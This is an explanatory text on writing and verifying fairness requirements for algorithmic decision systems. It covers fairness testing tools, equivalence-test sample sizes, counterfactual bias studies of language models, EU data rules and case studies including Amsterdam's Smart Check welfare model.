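Each program treats the groups equally, but the combined system has a gap of ten points. In group A, the same 80 people fail both tests. In group B, the check stops 60 people and the credit model refuses a different 60. An engineer could not have predicted this gap from the four separate pass rates alone, so the bank has to measure the combined result.

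Security engineers have the same problem. Suppose an online shop displays the last four digits of a customer's payment card on her account page, and a phone company accepts those digits as proof of identity. Neither practice may seem dangerous alone, but a thief who gets into the shop account can take over the customer's phone number. The phone company's check is safe only if nobody but the cardholder knows the digits, and, as with fairness, that assumption becomes false once the other part, the shop's page, exists.

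People will agree more easily about what went wrong in the security case than in the lending case. Nobody wants the thief to succeed, so the phone company should stop accepting the digits. But a bank might argue that a customer with a high risk of money laundering should get a lower credit limit, and that the score is working as intended. Ramadan and colleagues want engineers to uncover and report such flows whether or not the law permits them. Stakeholders then have to decide whether they consider the score's use in lending justified.

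### General-purpose language models

The loan model makes one kind of decision about one kind of person, while a general-purpose language model answers requests on almost any subject. One user may ask it to summarise a loan application and another to write a poem. Equal opportunity is undefined until someone specifies the favourable decision, who can receive it and who merits it. The language model's developer can't specify these for every use in advance.

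The organisation that uses the model can often specify fairness for its own decisions. Suppose the bank's loan officers read summaries written by a language model before they decide. The bank can keep its five-point limit for final decisions, because the decision and the applicants are the same as before. But K now includes an assumption about the summaries, such as that they omit favourable information equally often for both groups. The bank could test this with 1,000 applications, 500 from each group, that each explain a gap in employment. If the summaries omit the explanation in 50 cases from group A and 100 from group B, the assumption is false, and officers may refuse more people in group B without having seen their explanations.

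A developer who doesn't know how a model will be used can still write rules about pairs of requests. One rule might be that changing only the person's name in a request for financial advice shall not change the advice. Testing this requires a judgment about which differences are relevant, but no base rates or record of who would repay. A person's sex should usually not affect advice about saving, but it may matter to a question about symptoms, so the developer needs separate rules for different subjects.

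The approach of Bennaceur and colleagues offers a way to develop such rules, although they tested it on braking, not language models. Engineers would describe the kinds of request they want to cover, generate many examples, look for unfair differences and extend the description whenever users report a case it missed. They can list the main weather conditions and pedestrian movements for a car, but not everything people might type into a language model. Even if 10,000 pairs of requests showed no difference, the result would support a claim only about the subjects and wordings the engineers included. A developer can also state which uses the tests do not cover, such as deciding who gets a loan, so that a bank knows it must supply the missing requirement and evidence itself.

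## Checking whether a model meets its fairness requirement

A developer who has tested 10,000 pairs of requests, or a bank that has compared the approval rates of two groups, still has to decide what the results prove. Engineers have long had to make the same decision about security and usability.

In a penetration test, a company hires people to attack its own system. Getting into a customer's account proves that the system has a flaw, but failing to get in doesn't prove that it has none, because these testers may have missed a flaw in the time they had.

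Engineers check usability by giving people a task and watching them. Suppose a bank requires that at least 90% of first-time applicants complete its form without help. If 95% of them really can, a trial with roughly 200 people will probably show that the form meets the requirement.

Brun and Meliou give three reasons why fairness is harder to verify than ordinary correctness:

- Fairness often concerns many decisions together. One wrong repayment figure proves that a loan calculator is faulty, but no single refusal proves that approval rates are unequal.
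- It depends on who applies, so a result for one population may not hold for another.
- It is often probabilistic, and many verification tools can't handle probabilities.

All three are also true of the usability requirement, which engineers manage to test. Fairness is harder to test because the bank has to compare groups, can't see whether the people it refuses would have repaid, and may not know which group anyone belongs to. Criteria for individuals avoid much of this difficulty. If two applications differ only in sex and get different answers, that pair is a counterexample, much like a successful break-in.

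### Pairs of invented applicants

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced Themis, a program that looks for such pairs automatically. An engineer gives it the software, the possible values of each input, the attributes to test, a confidence level and a margin of error. Themis then works as follows:

1. It invents an applicant by choosing a random value for every input.
2. It runs the software and stores the decision, so that it never has to run the same applicant twice.
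3. It changes only the tested attributes, and tries their other values until the decision changes or no values are left.
4. If the decision changed, it counts the applicant as a case of discrimination.
5. It repeats this until the margin of error is small enough.

The "causal discrimination score" is the share of invented applicants whose decision changed. If that share is *p* after *r* applicants, the margin of error is *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*), where *z* is 2.58 for 99% confidence. For a score of about 11%, Themis needs about 260 applicants to reduce the margin to five percentage points. Nobody has to supply the correct decisions, because any difference between an applicant's two decisions is itself a failure.

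Themis can also search for every combination of attributes on which the software discriminates. Adding an attribute to a combination cannot lower its score, so once a combination exceeds the limit, Themis skips all larger ones that contain it. On average, this reduced the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight programs that predicted people's income or credit. Twelve versions used methods that researchers had designed to avoid discrimination, including a decision tree trained on census data not to discriminate by gender. The shares of men and women who received a favourable result from this tree differed by 0.5 percentage points, but changing only a person's gender changed 11% of its decisions. The difference in shares was small because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Changing only a person's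 race changed 38% of the tree's decisions.

These scores describe randomly generated people, many of whom could hardly exist, so the 11% is not an estimate for any bank's customers. An engineer can give Themis a realistic set of applicants instead, but it then reports no confidence level. Like any test that changes only the protected attribute, the causal score can't reveal proxies for that attribute. A few scores must also be slightly wrong, because the difference between groups is larger than the causal score, and the paper proves that it can't be.

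A later tool, Aequitas, also begins with random inputs. According to *Fairway* (2020), it then makes small changes to each discriminatory input to find more like it. This gives developers more examples for debugging, but the extra examples don't show how common the problem is.

### Pairs of texts for language models

Themis needs inputs with a fixed list of values, so it can't test a model that reads free text. Testers of language models use pairs of texts instead. *GenFair* (2025) describes generating them at random, from templates with a slot for an attribute such as age, or from grammar rules. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), language models write the test applications. The models first create a candidate with no signs of identity, then add signs to make variants. The paper warns that these signs may be stereotyped or unrealistic and suggests that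 people review a sample.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real jobs, where the candidates in a pair differed only in their names. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, chose candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models. A bank that upgrades its language model therefore can't rely on fairness test results from the old one.

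In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after correction. Gao and colleagues also tested one of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, and found that it favoured Black names by about one point. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different applications and an average over five models can hide a small gap in one of them.

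Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the design of a test can affect its verdict:

- When four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked what such a request was for, they identified a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties reveal nothing about race.
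- Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any demographic difference.
- New instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black candidates relative to White ones by 0.32 points. The two groups had in fact received different applications, and on the same applications the effect was 0.01.

One study planted disparities in a model to check whether its fairness test could detect them. The test recovered 0.48 of a planted disparity of 0.50, but could not reliably tell disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. A bank could do the same by adding a ten-point penalty for group B to a copy of its loan model and checking whether its test detects the penalty.

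### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input, including untested ones. Brun and Meliou note that engineers can express some fairness criteria as probabilistic properties of a program. For equal opportunity, the property is that P(*d* = 1 | *Y* = 1) differs by at most 0.05 between groups A and B. To prove it, an engineer needs the program and a population model, which states how common each kind of applicant is.

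Suppose a simple program approves everyone who earns at least €30,000 and has never missed a payment. According to the population model, 95% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 92% in group B earn that much. In both groups, 96% of creditworthy applicants at every income level have never missed a payment. The program then approves 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 0.92 × 0.96 = 88.3% in group B. The gap is 2.9 points, with no sampling error.

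If only 85% of creditworthy applicants in group B earn €30,000 the next year, the gap rises to 9.6 points. The proof is still valid, but only for the earlier population. Learned models also have far more inputs, which makes the calculation harder. Engineers have to estimate a population model for all those inputs from data, so the sampling error returns.

Ramadan and colleagues review two such tools. FairSquare verifies probabilistic assertions in a program's source code. MBFair checks a design before anyone writes the code, but it covers only individual fairness in software made of if-then rules, not learned models. Individual criteria are easier to prove because they don't require a model of the population. For example, an engineer can check that the weight for sex in a logistic regression is zero, which proves that changing only the applicant's sex never changes the decision.

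### How many applicants a test needs

For group criteria, most banks will have to rely on samples. Suppose a bank compares 50 applicants from each of two groups and finds that it approved 40 from one and 34 from the other. The approval rates differ by 12 percentage points, but the difference is not statistically significant. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, the bank could pass most easily by collecting very little data.

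The remedy is to change the test's starting assumption. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) recommends that an outside auditor start by assuming that the model is fair and look for evidence against this. A company that wants to show that its model is fair might instead start by assuming that it is unfair.

*Equivalence Tests* explains the usual procedure for this, two one-sided tests. One must rule out a gap of five points or more in favour of group A, and the other must rule out such a gap in favour of group B. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) applies the procedure to prices. When there are too few data, the verdict is "Insufficient Information" rather than a pass.

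If both groups have the same true approval rate *p* and the limit is *m*, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a model whose true gap is *m* to 5%. The 1.282 gives a model with no gap an 80% chance of passing. With *p* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.05, *n* is 8.57 × 0.32/0.0025, or about 1,100. The model then passes if the measured gap is below about 2.2 percentage points.

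| What the bank wants to show | True rates | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates differ by less than 5 points | 80%, 80% | 1,100 applicants |
| The same | 80%, 78% | 2,300 applicants |
| Approval rates differ by less than 3 points | 80%, 80% | 3,050 applicants |
| Approval rates among creditworthy applicants differ by less than 5 points | 90%, 90% | 620 applicants who would repay |

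At the base rates in the loan example, finding 620 people in each group who would repay takes about 775 applicants from group A and 1,030 from group B. Equal opportunity often needs a larger sample than demographic parity because only the applicants who would repay count. In an income-prediction example by Singh and colleagues, it needed about 1.6 times as many people. The loan example needs slightly fewer, because rates near 90% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 80%.

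At approval rates of 80%, a model cannot pass the test with fewer than about 350 people per group, even if the measured gap is zero. Suppose the bank divides its 2,000 applicants from one quarter by group, sex and five age bands. The 20 subgroups would average 100 people each, and a comparison between two of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points.

If the bank compares 19 subgroups with the largest one and tests for differences at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even if the model is fair. If it requires all 19 to pass an equivalence test, a fair model will often fail at least one. Singh and colleagues leave open how to reduce the sample sizes when there are many groups. For small groups, the bank can combine data from several quarters or accept a wider limit. Otherwise it should report the result for those groups as unknown.

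### Outcomes that nobody observes

The 620 repayers per group have to include applicants the bank refused, and the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid. If it calculates equal opportunity from its repayment records alone, it will get 100% in both groups, because everyone in those records was approved.

The random loans in the rewritten requirement would supply the missing outcomes, but they go to only about 10 refused applicants from group A and 20 from group B each quarter. To have an 80% chance of passing a fair model at the five-point limit, the bank would need about 120 such loans in group A and 240 in group B, which would take three years. About 280 of these 360 borrowers would not repay. If the bank retrains its model every quarter, the result would be an average over 12 models.

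A cheaper method is to find out how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those who got a loan elsewhere were probably better risks than those who did not. Estimating repayment from the records of approved borrowers has a similar weakness.

### Access to group data

The bank also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Ramadan and colleagues explain that companies in Europe have to check high-risk systems for discrimination, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of the sensitive data they need for this. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are sensitive under the GDPR but sex and age are not, so a European bank can compare men and women much more easily than ethnic groups.

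Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, eases this restriction where the processing is "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed the weaker test of necessity, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, but the Council and the Parliament both insisted on the stricter one. The European Union also set conditions, including these:

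- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them, for example by replacing names with codes.
- No other party gets access to them.
- The company deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company records why it needed them.

Some of these conditions could complicate testing. The bank can test pairs of invented applicants without any sensitive data, so it will have to explain why that isn't enough. It can say that such pairs don't measure approval rates among real applicants. The ban on access by other parties may make it harder to bring in an outside auditor, and deleting the data makes it harder to repeat an analysis later. The article also doesn't require applicants to state their ethnicity.

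The rules may change again. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that, as of 1 July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process.

### A Dutch audit without individual group data

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried out a tool for auditors who have no group data. They used it on a case in which an earlier audit had found discrimination. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. To help choose whom to investigate, it used a simple rule that gave students a higher risk score if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents.

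For more than ten years, nobody noticed that this put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

The tool starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the chosen metric varies most. It finds the clusters in 80% of the data and uses the rest to check that the differences between them are not due to chance. For 2014, Holstege and colleagues got three clusters:

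| Typical students | Number | Rated high-risk | Non-European migration background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At university, living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The tool did not use the figures in the last column. The researchers estimated them afterwards from national statistics office totals that did not identify individual students. Without that column, the table shows only that the rule selected students by the characteristics its designers had chosen. The tool would likewise report that a loan model refuses many people with large debts, which is what the bank wants. Holstege and colleagues therefore call the tool a starting point for human experts. A bank could follow their whole procedure if a statistics office gave it similar totals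 for its area.

Like a lender, DUO did not observe every outcome. It knew whether the grant was justified for only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the two years studied, because it had manually reviewed only those cases. The audit therefore tested for demographic parity, comparing how often students were rated high-risk across groups, and did not compare error rates.

### From evidence to a claim

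A bank that has tested its model in several ways needs to explain what the results show together. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the loan model, the main claim might be that approval rates for creditworthy applicants in groups A and B differ by less than five percentage points.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
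|---|---|---|
| The measured gap is small enough | Equivalence test that includes the random loans | The bank has retrained the model since |
| The test can detect a gap | It reported a penalty that engineers had planted | The planted penalty was much larger than five points |
| The sample resembles current applicants | Comparison of incomes and types of job | A new advertising campaign |
| The records show who would repay | Follow-up of people recorded as defaulters | Many of them later paid in full |
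| Loan officers do not widen the gap | Comparison of the model's decisions with the final ones | Officers overturn refusals mainly for group A |

The last column helps critics see which part of the argument to attack. An applicants' group might accept the statistics but not the repayment records. The bank should ask such a group, or an independent reviewer, to look for weaknesses, because the people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed.

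All of this evidence is for verifying whether the model meets its requirement. Testing another 10,000 applicants would measure the gap more precisely, but it would not settle whether the bank should have required equal approval rates.

### Monitoring after release

The evidence also goes out of date. Applicants change, developers retrain the model, and live use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed, as it did in Amsterdam's pilot of its welfare model. The bank can check approval rates, applicants' incomes and loan officers' decisions every month, but it has to wait a year for repayment figures.

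Some of the movement in these numbers is due to chance. With 1,000 applicants per group and true approval rates of 80% in both, the measured gap will be within 3.5 points of zero in 95% of quarters. A bank that adjusts its thresholds after every three-point gap could make a fair model less fair.

Repeated testing can also let an unfair model pass. If the true gap is exactly five points, the model has a 5% chance of passing each quarter's equivalence test, but a 46% chance of passing at least once in 12 quarters. The bank should therefore publish every result and decide in advance what it will do about a bad one. For example, it could send all refusals to loan officers after two quarters with a gap above five points.

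Monitoring should also include complaints, because they can show that the requirement itself is wrong. Suppose the gap stays at one point for a year, but most complaints come from late payers whom the bank counts as defaulters. The bank would have to change its definition of repayment and then test the model again.

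## What happened when organisations tried to specify fairness

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, looked fair in the city's tests but was unfair in live use. It is probably the best-documented case of an organisation choosing a fairness criterion, adjusting a model to meet it and checking the result on real applicants. The city shared its code and results with investigative journalists, who analysed them in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. With MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, they also interviewed the people involved for a longer story, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

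### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and visit her home unannounced. Investigations can delay her payments, and according to a city policy adviser, investigators uncover no wrongdoing in more than half of them.

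In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than the caseworkers. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

A national algorithm for detecting fraud in childcare benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model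 scored each application, and a score above 0.56 led to an investigation.

The city also assessed the effects on data protection and human rights, according to its public *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register. The consulting firm Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission both approved the project.

### An objection that no metric could express

City employees first presented the plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. The Council's 15 members include benefit recipients and advocates, who are much closer to refused applicants than the people most projects consult. The city changed the design in response to their comments, for example by reducing the number of variables and removing age. But two more meetings failed to convince the members, and after six months they stopped taking part. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens'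 fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate".

This was a failure of elicitation, although the city had asked the right people and they had answered clearly. The Council objected to the purpose of the system, but a fairness metric can only compare how a system treats different groups. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged the same share of every group, the Council would still have wanted the city to stop.

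Requirements engineers can write such an objection as a clear requirement: "The city shall not use an algorithm to select applicants for investigation." This is easier to check than any fairness metric. In a WinWin negotiation, it would have been a win condition that conflicted with the city's own, and the stakeholders could have agreed to abandon the project. Instead, the city built the model against the Council's advice, while using the Council's suggestions on how to build it.

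Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may be right, but a stakeholder who rejects every version of a system has still stated a requirement. The members also had needs that a different project could have met. Like other advocates, they wanted less paperwork, less distrust and benefits that kept up with the cost of living. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. An analyst who began with claimants' problems might have proposed that.

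Elected politicians could have decided whether the purpose was acceptable, but the city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work and in the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She thinks the city never properly discussed what kind of profiling is justified, which she considers a political question.

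The city's later descriptions leave out the Council's opposition to the project. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* lists Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and credits the Council with "valuable input". Goelzer (2024) used the same words in *Slimme Check*, eight months after the city had stopped the pilot. A record of dissent, like the one WinWin keeps, would have prevented this omission.

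### One metric and one corrected characteristic

The city based its fairness criterion on the harm of being investigated without cause. It chose the false positive share, the fraction of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. If the shares are equal, each group bears unjustified investigations in proportion to its size. The city also considered the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, but thought it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions and not enough on the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

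Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first model:

| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
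| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. Lighthouse Reports adds that when the groups differ, improving fairness by one definition will always worsen it by another. This goes further than the impossibility results, which show only that certain criteria can't all be satisfied together. A more accurate model might still improve on several of them at once.

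The city's criterion also has a weakness, because a model can satisfy it while flagging innocent applicants more often in one group than in the other. According to the figures in the table, about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have satisfied the criterion exactly, but it would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and only 26% of their Dutch counterparts. A non-Dutch applicant with a correct application could reasonably call that unfair. Whether the city should share the burden equally between groups or between innocent individuals is a question about what fairness means, and the Participation Council might have had an opinion on which to choose.

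To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city made the same comparison for its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

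The developers then reweighted the training data, which means that they changed how much each past case counted when the model learned:

| Past case | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | Counts more | Counts less |
| Not worth investigating | Counts less | Counts more |

Reweighting can change the scores even though nationality is not an input. Suppose that having several registered addresses is more common among non-Western applicants. After reweighting, a larger share of the cases with several addresses counts as harmless, so the model treats having several addresses as a weaker warning sign.

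Reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly investigated, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had also widened substantially.

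De Zwart warned the city in a letter that reweighting would not guarantee fairness to people with several disadvantages, such as women with a migration background. He argued that even if the city corrected for that, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. No specification can cover every combination, but it can list the groups that matter most and set a limit for each. With such limits in place, the developers would have had to report the gaps for men and parents as failures before the pilot, or persuade someone to accept them.

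### Live applicants were different

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register. Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and the people it flagged could now be investigated. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The gap by nationality had reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to face a wrongful investigation. The model also referred more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding applications with problems.

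The city's tests had not predicted any of this, so verification failed as well. One likely reason is that the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations of people who were not typical applicants. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the city relied on a false assumption about the world, namely that past investigations resembled new applications.

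The labels were also unreliable. City employees had decided which past cases were worth investigating, and the city admitted that this judgment was open to interpretation. If employees had been too suspicious of a group, the model could learn to flag that group too often, and a test based on similar judgments would count some of those unjustified flags as correct.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for live applicants, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to correct. It found the reversed bias harder to explain, though this may be partly due to chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. The difference of 2.2 percentage points would be within the margin of error of about three points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the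 same relative difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant. The 22% alone therefore doesn't show that the model would have continued to disadvantage women.

Lighthouse Reports describes the audit's limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust these numbers, although they saw no sign of manipulation and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. They were more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall findings were the same, but small differences between groups should be read with caution.

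### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning and others on the project had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

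The city then returned to screening by caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds this part of the decision difficult because the old process has many of the same problems. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

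Whether the city was right to stop depends on what the fairness requirement was. If Smart Check had to be fairer than the caseworkers, the city needed to compare the two on the same applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that this comparison was no longer possible, because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center story, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications. If the requirement was an absolute limit on the gap between groups, the city should have applied it to the caseworkers too.

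Software should arguably face a stricter limit than caseworkers. A model applies the same mistake to every applicant, while caseworkers' mistakes may vary, and Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association fears that officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls". But an applicant who is wrongly investigated is no better off because a person selected her. A specification should state whether the limit is absolute or relative to the existing process, because the same pilot result may meet one kind of limit and fail the other.

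### What practitioners do about fairness requirements

Few organisations document their choices as thoroughly as Amsterdam did. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. The invitations did not mention fairness, so the sample should include people with no special interest in it. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average. Some answers fit more than one category and others fit none, so the numbers for each question don't always add up to 26:

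| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How do you collect fairness requirements? | Working on the data (11), asking stakeholders or experts (10), using metrics (1) |
| Where do you document them? | Shared platforms (11), no official documentation (10), special fairness documents (4), logs and databases (3) |
| How do you measure whether the system meets them? | Little or no evaluation (12), ordinary performance measures (11), fairness metrics (3) |
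| How do you weigh fairness against performance, usability and deadlines? | It plays no part (16), it is negotiable (6), it is a core value (4) |

The most common way of collecting requirements is to work on the data, which includes balancing groups, removing outliers and deciding which attributes to use. In requirements engineering, most of these count as solutions rather than requirements. A team that balances its data without first deciding what should be equal cannot tell whether it has succeeded. One data scientist treated customers with very high incomes as outliers because there were too few of them to model. That may be a sensible technical choice, but it doesn't specify whom the model should treat fairly.

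The ten people who mentioned stakeholders or experts may not have meant the people the system affects. The answers quoted by Boufaied et al. refer to supervisors, clients and colleagues. In a more promising example, a data scientist met with the finance department and agreed to exclude information about "special abilities" from a model, but the people this rule was meant to protect do not seem to have taken part.

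Several participants confused fairness with accuracy. One thought that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Another's example of a fairness requirement was that a model shall "consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". That requirement is clear and testable, but it concerns roads and would protect people only if, say, poorer residents mostly used the roads on which the model performed badly.

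A data science manager gave the clearest support for writing fairness down, saying that it would lose priority "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement". An engineer whose team had no fairness requirement said that there was therefore no trade-off to make. When asked about adding features, 16 of the 26 people put them ahead of fairness, and one of the 16 called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

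These counts are not reliable estimates of how common each practice is. The sample is small, and many participants worked in areas such as computer vision or telecommunications, and their projects may not have involved decisions about people. Only six had more than five years of experience. The interviewers also had to explain fairness to participants who didn't know the term, which probably influenced their later answers. Their unfamiliarity with the term is still informative, because they had all worked on AI systems.

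Practitioners' publications show a similar pattern. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* collected 686 passages from 65 blog posts, reports and other non-academic articles. Of the passages about managing fairness, the largest group (55) concerned model training and ways to reduce bias. Another 31 were about monitoring and evaluation, and 30 were about data. Only 14 concerned requirements and policy principles, even though the search terms included "requirement" and "specification". Some of those 14 were about general ethical principles rather than anything a tester could check.

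The same three researchers carried out both studies, which weakens this confirmation. People also tend to write about what is new or easy to explain, so a lack of articles about fairness requirements doesn't prove that nobody writes such requirements. In the survey by Habibullah and colleagues, a different group, people in industry gave fairness a lower rating, which makes it more plausible that fairness gets little attention when a project is short of time.

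### A prototype at ING Bank

In *Multi-Level Fairness Framework*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sethia (2021) tried to improve how ING Bank specifies fairness. She interviewed nine people at the bank about three machine learning models. The bank divides the work among a model owner, who requests the model and makes the main decisions; a developer, who builds it; and a domain expert, who knows the business. Sethia concluded that people in these roles needed help considering fairness at all, specifying what it meant for a model, and explaining it to colleagues with different backgrounds.

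She designed a digital workflow with three levels:

1. The developer describes the model and the stages of building it, such as data collection and training.
2. The owner marks each fairness definition as mandatory, worth an experiment or not applicable. The software shows the developer the matching metrics, and the developer can look up methods for reducing unfairness.
3. The owner and the domain expert consider the social context, using past incidents and dilemmas. They state which inequalities the model may take into account. They might allow differences in talent, for example, but not differences people are born with.

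In Sethia's example of a credit-risk model, the bank wants equalized odds for men and women, so the developer needs data on gender, and the bank's data protection officer has to approve this. Recording this trade-off connects the fairness criterion to the data it requires, which is easy to overlook when a team chooses a metric from a list.

However, the order of the levels could cause problems, because Sethia lets users choose definitions and technical methods before discussing the social context, which they can add over time. This makes the workflow easier to start using, but a team might settle on equalized odds and never ask what the metric is for. The workflow is also designed for the bank's own staff. A domain expert may know a great deal about applicants, but refused applicants have no role, so an objection like the Participation Council's would reach the developers only if an employee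 raised it.

Sethia built a prototype and tested it in four interviews, two with people acting as model developers and two with people acting as model owners. Each participant first listed the steps they would take to make an imaginary credit-risk model fair, or to define its fairness requirements. They then used the prototype and answered questions such as whether they now considered more steps than before. Their answers can show whether the prototype prompts people to think of something new, but almost any checklist might do that, and the wording of the question encourages people to say yes. Sethia deliberately did not test whether the resulting requirements were correct for a model, so the study does not show whether the workflow would lead to fairer lending.

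### Comparing teams with and without the methods

None of the studies described here compares teams that used requirements methods for fairness with teams that did not. The ten earlier studies that Boufaied and colleagues list are interviews, surveys and a design workshop. They can show what practitioners do and find difficult, but not whether an elicitation method or a written criterion would have changed the outcome.

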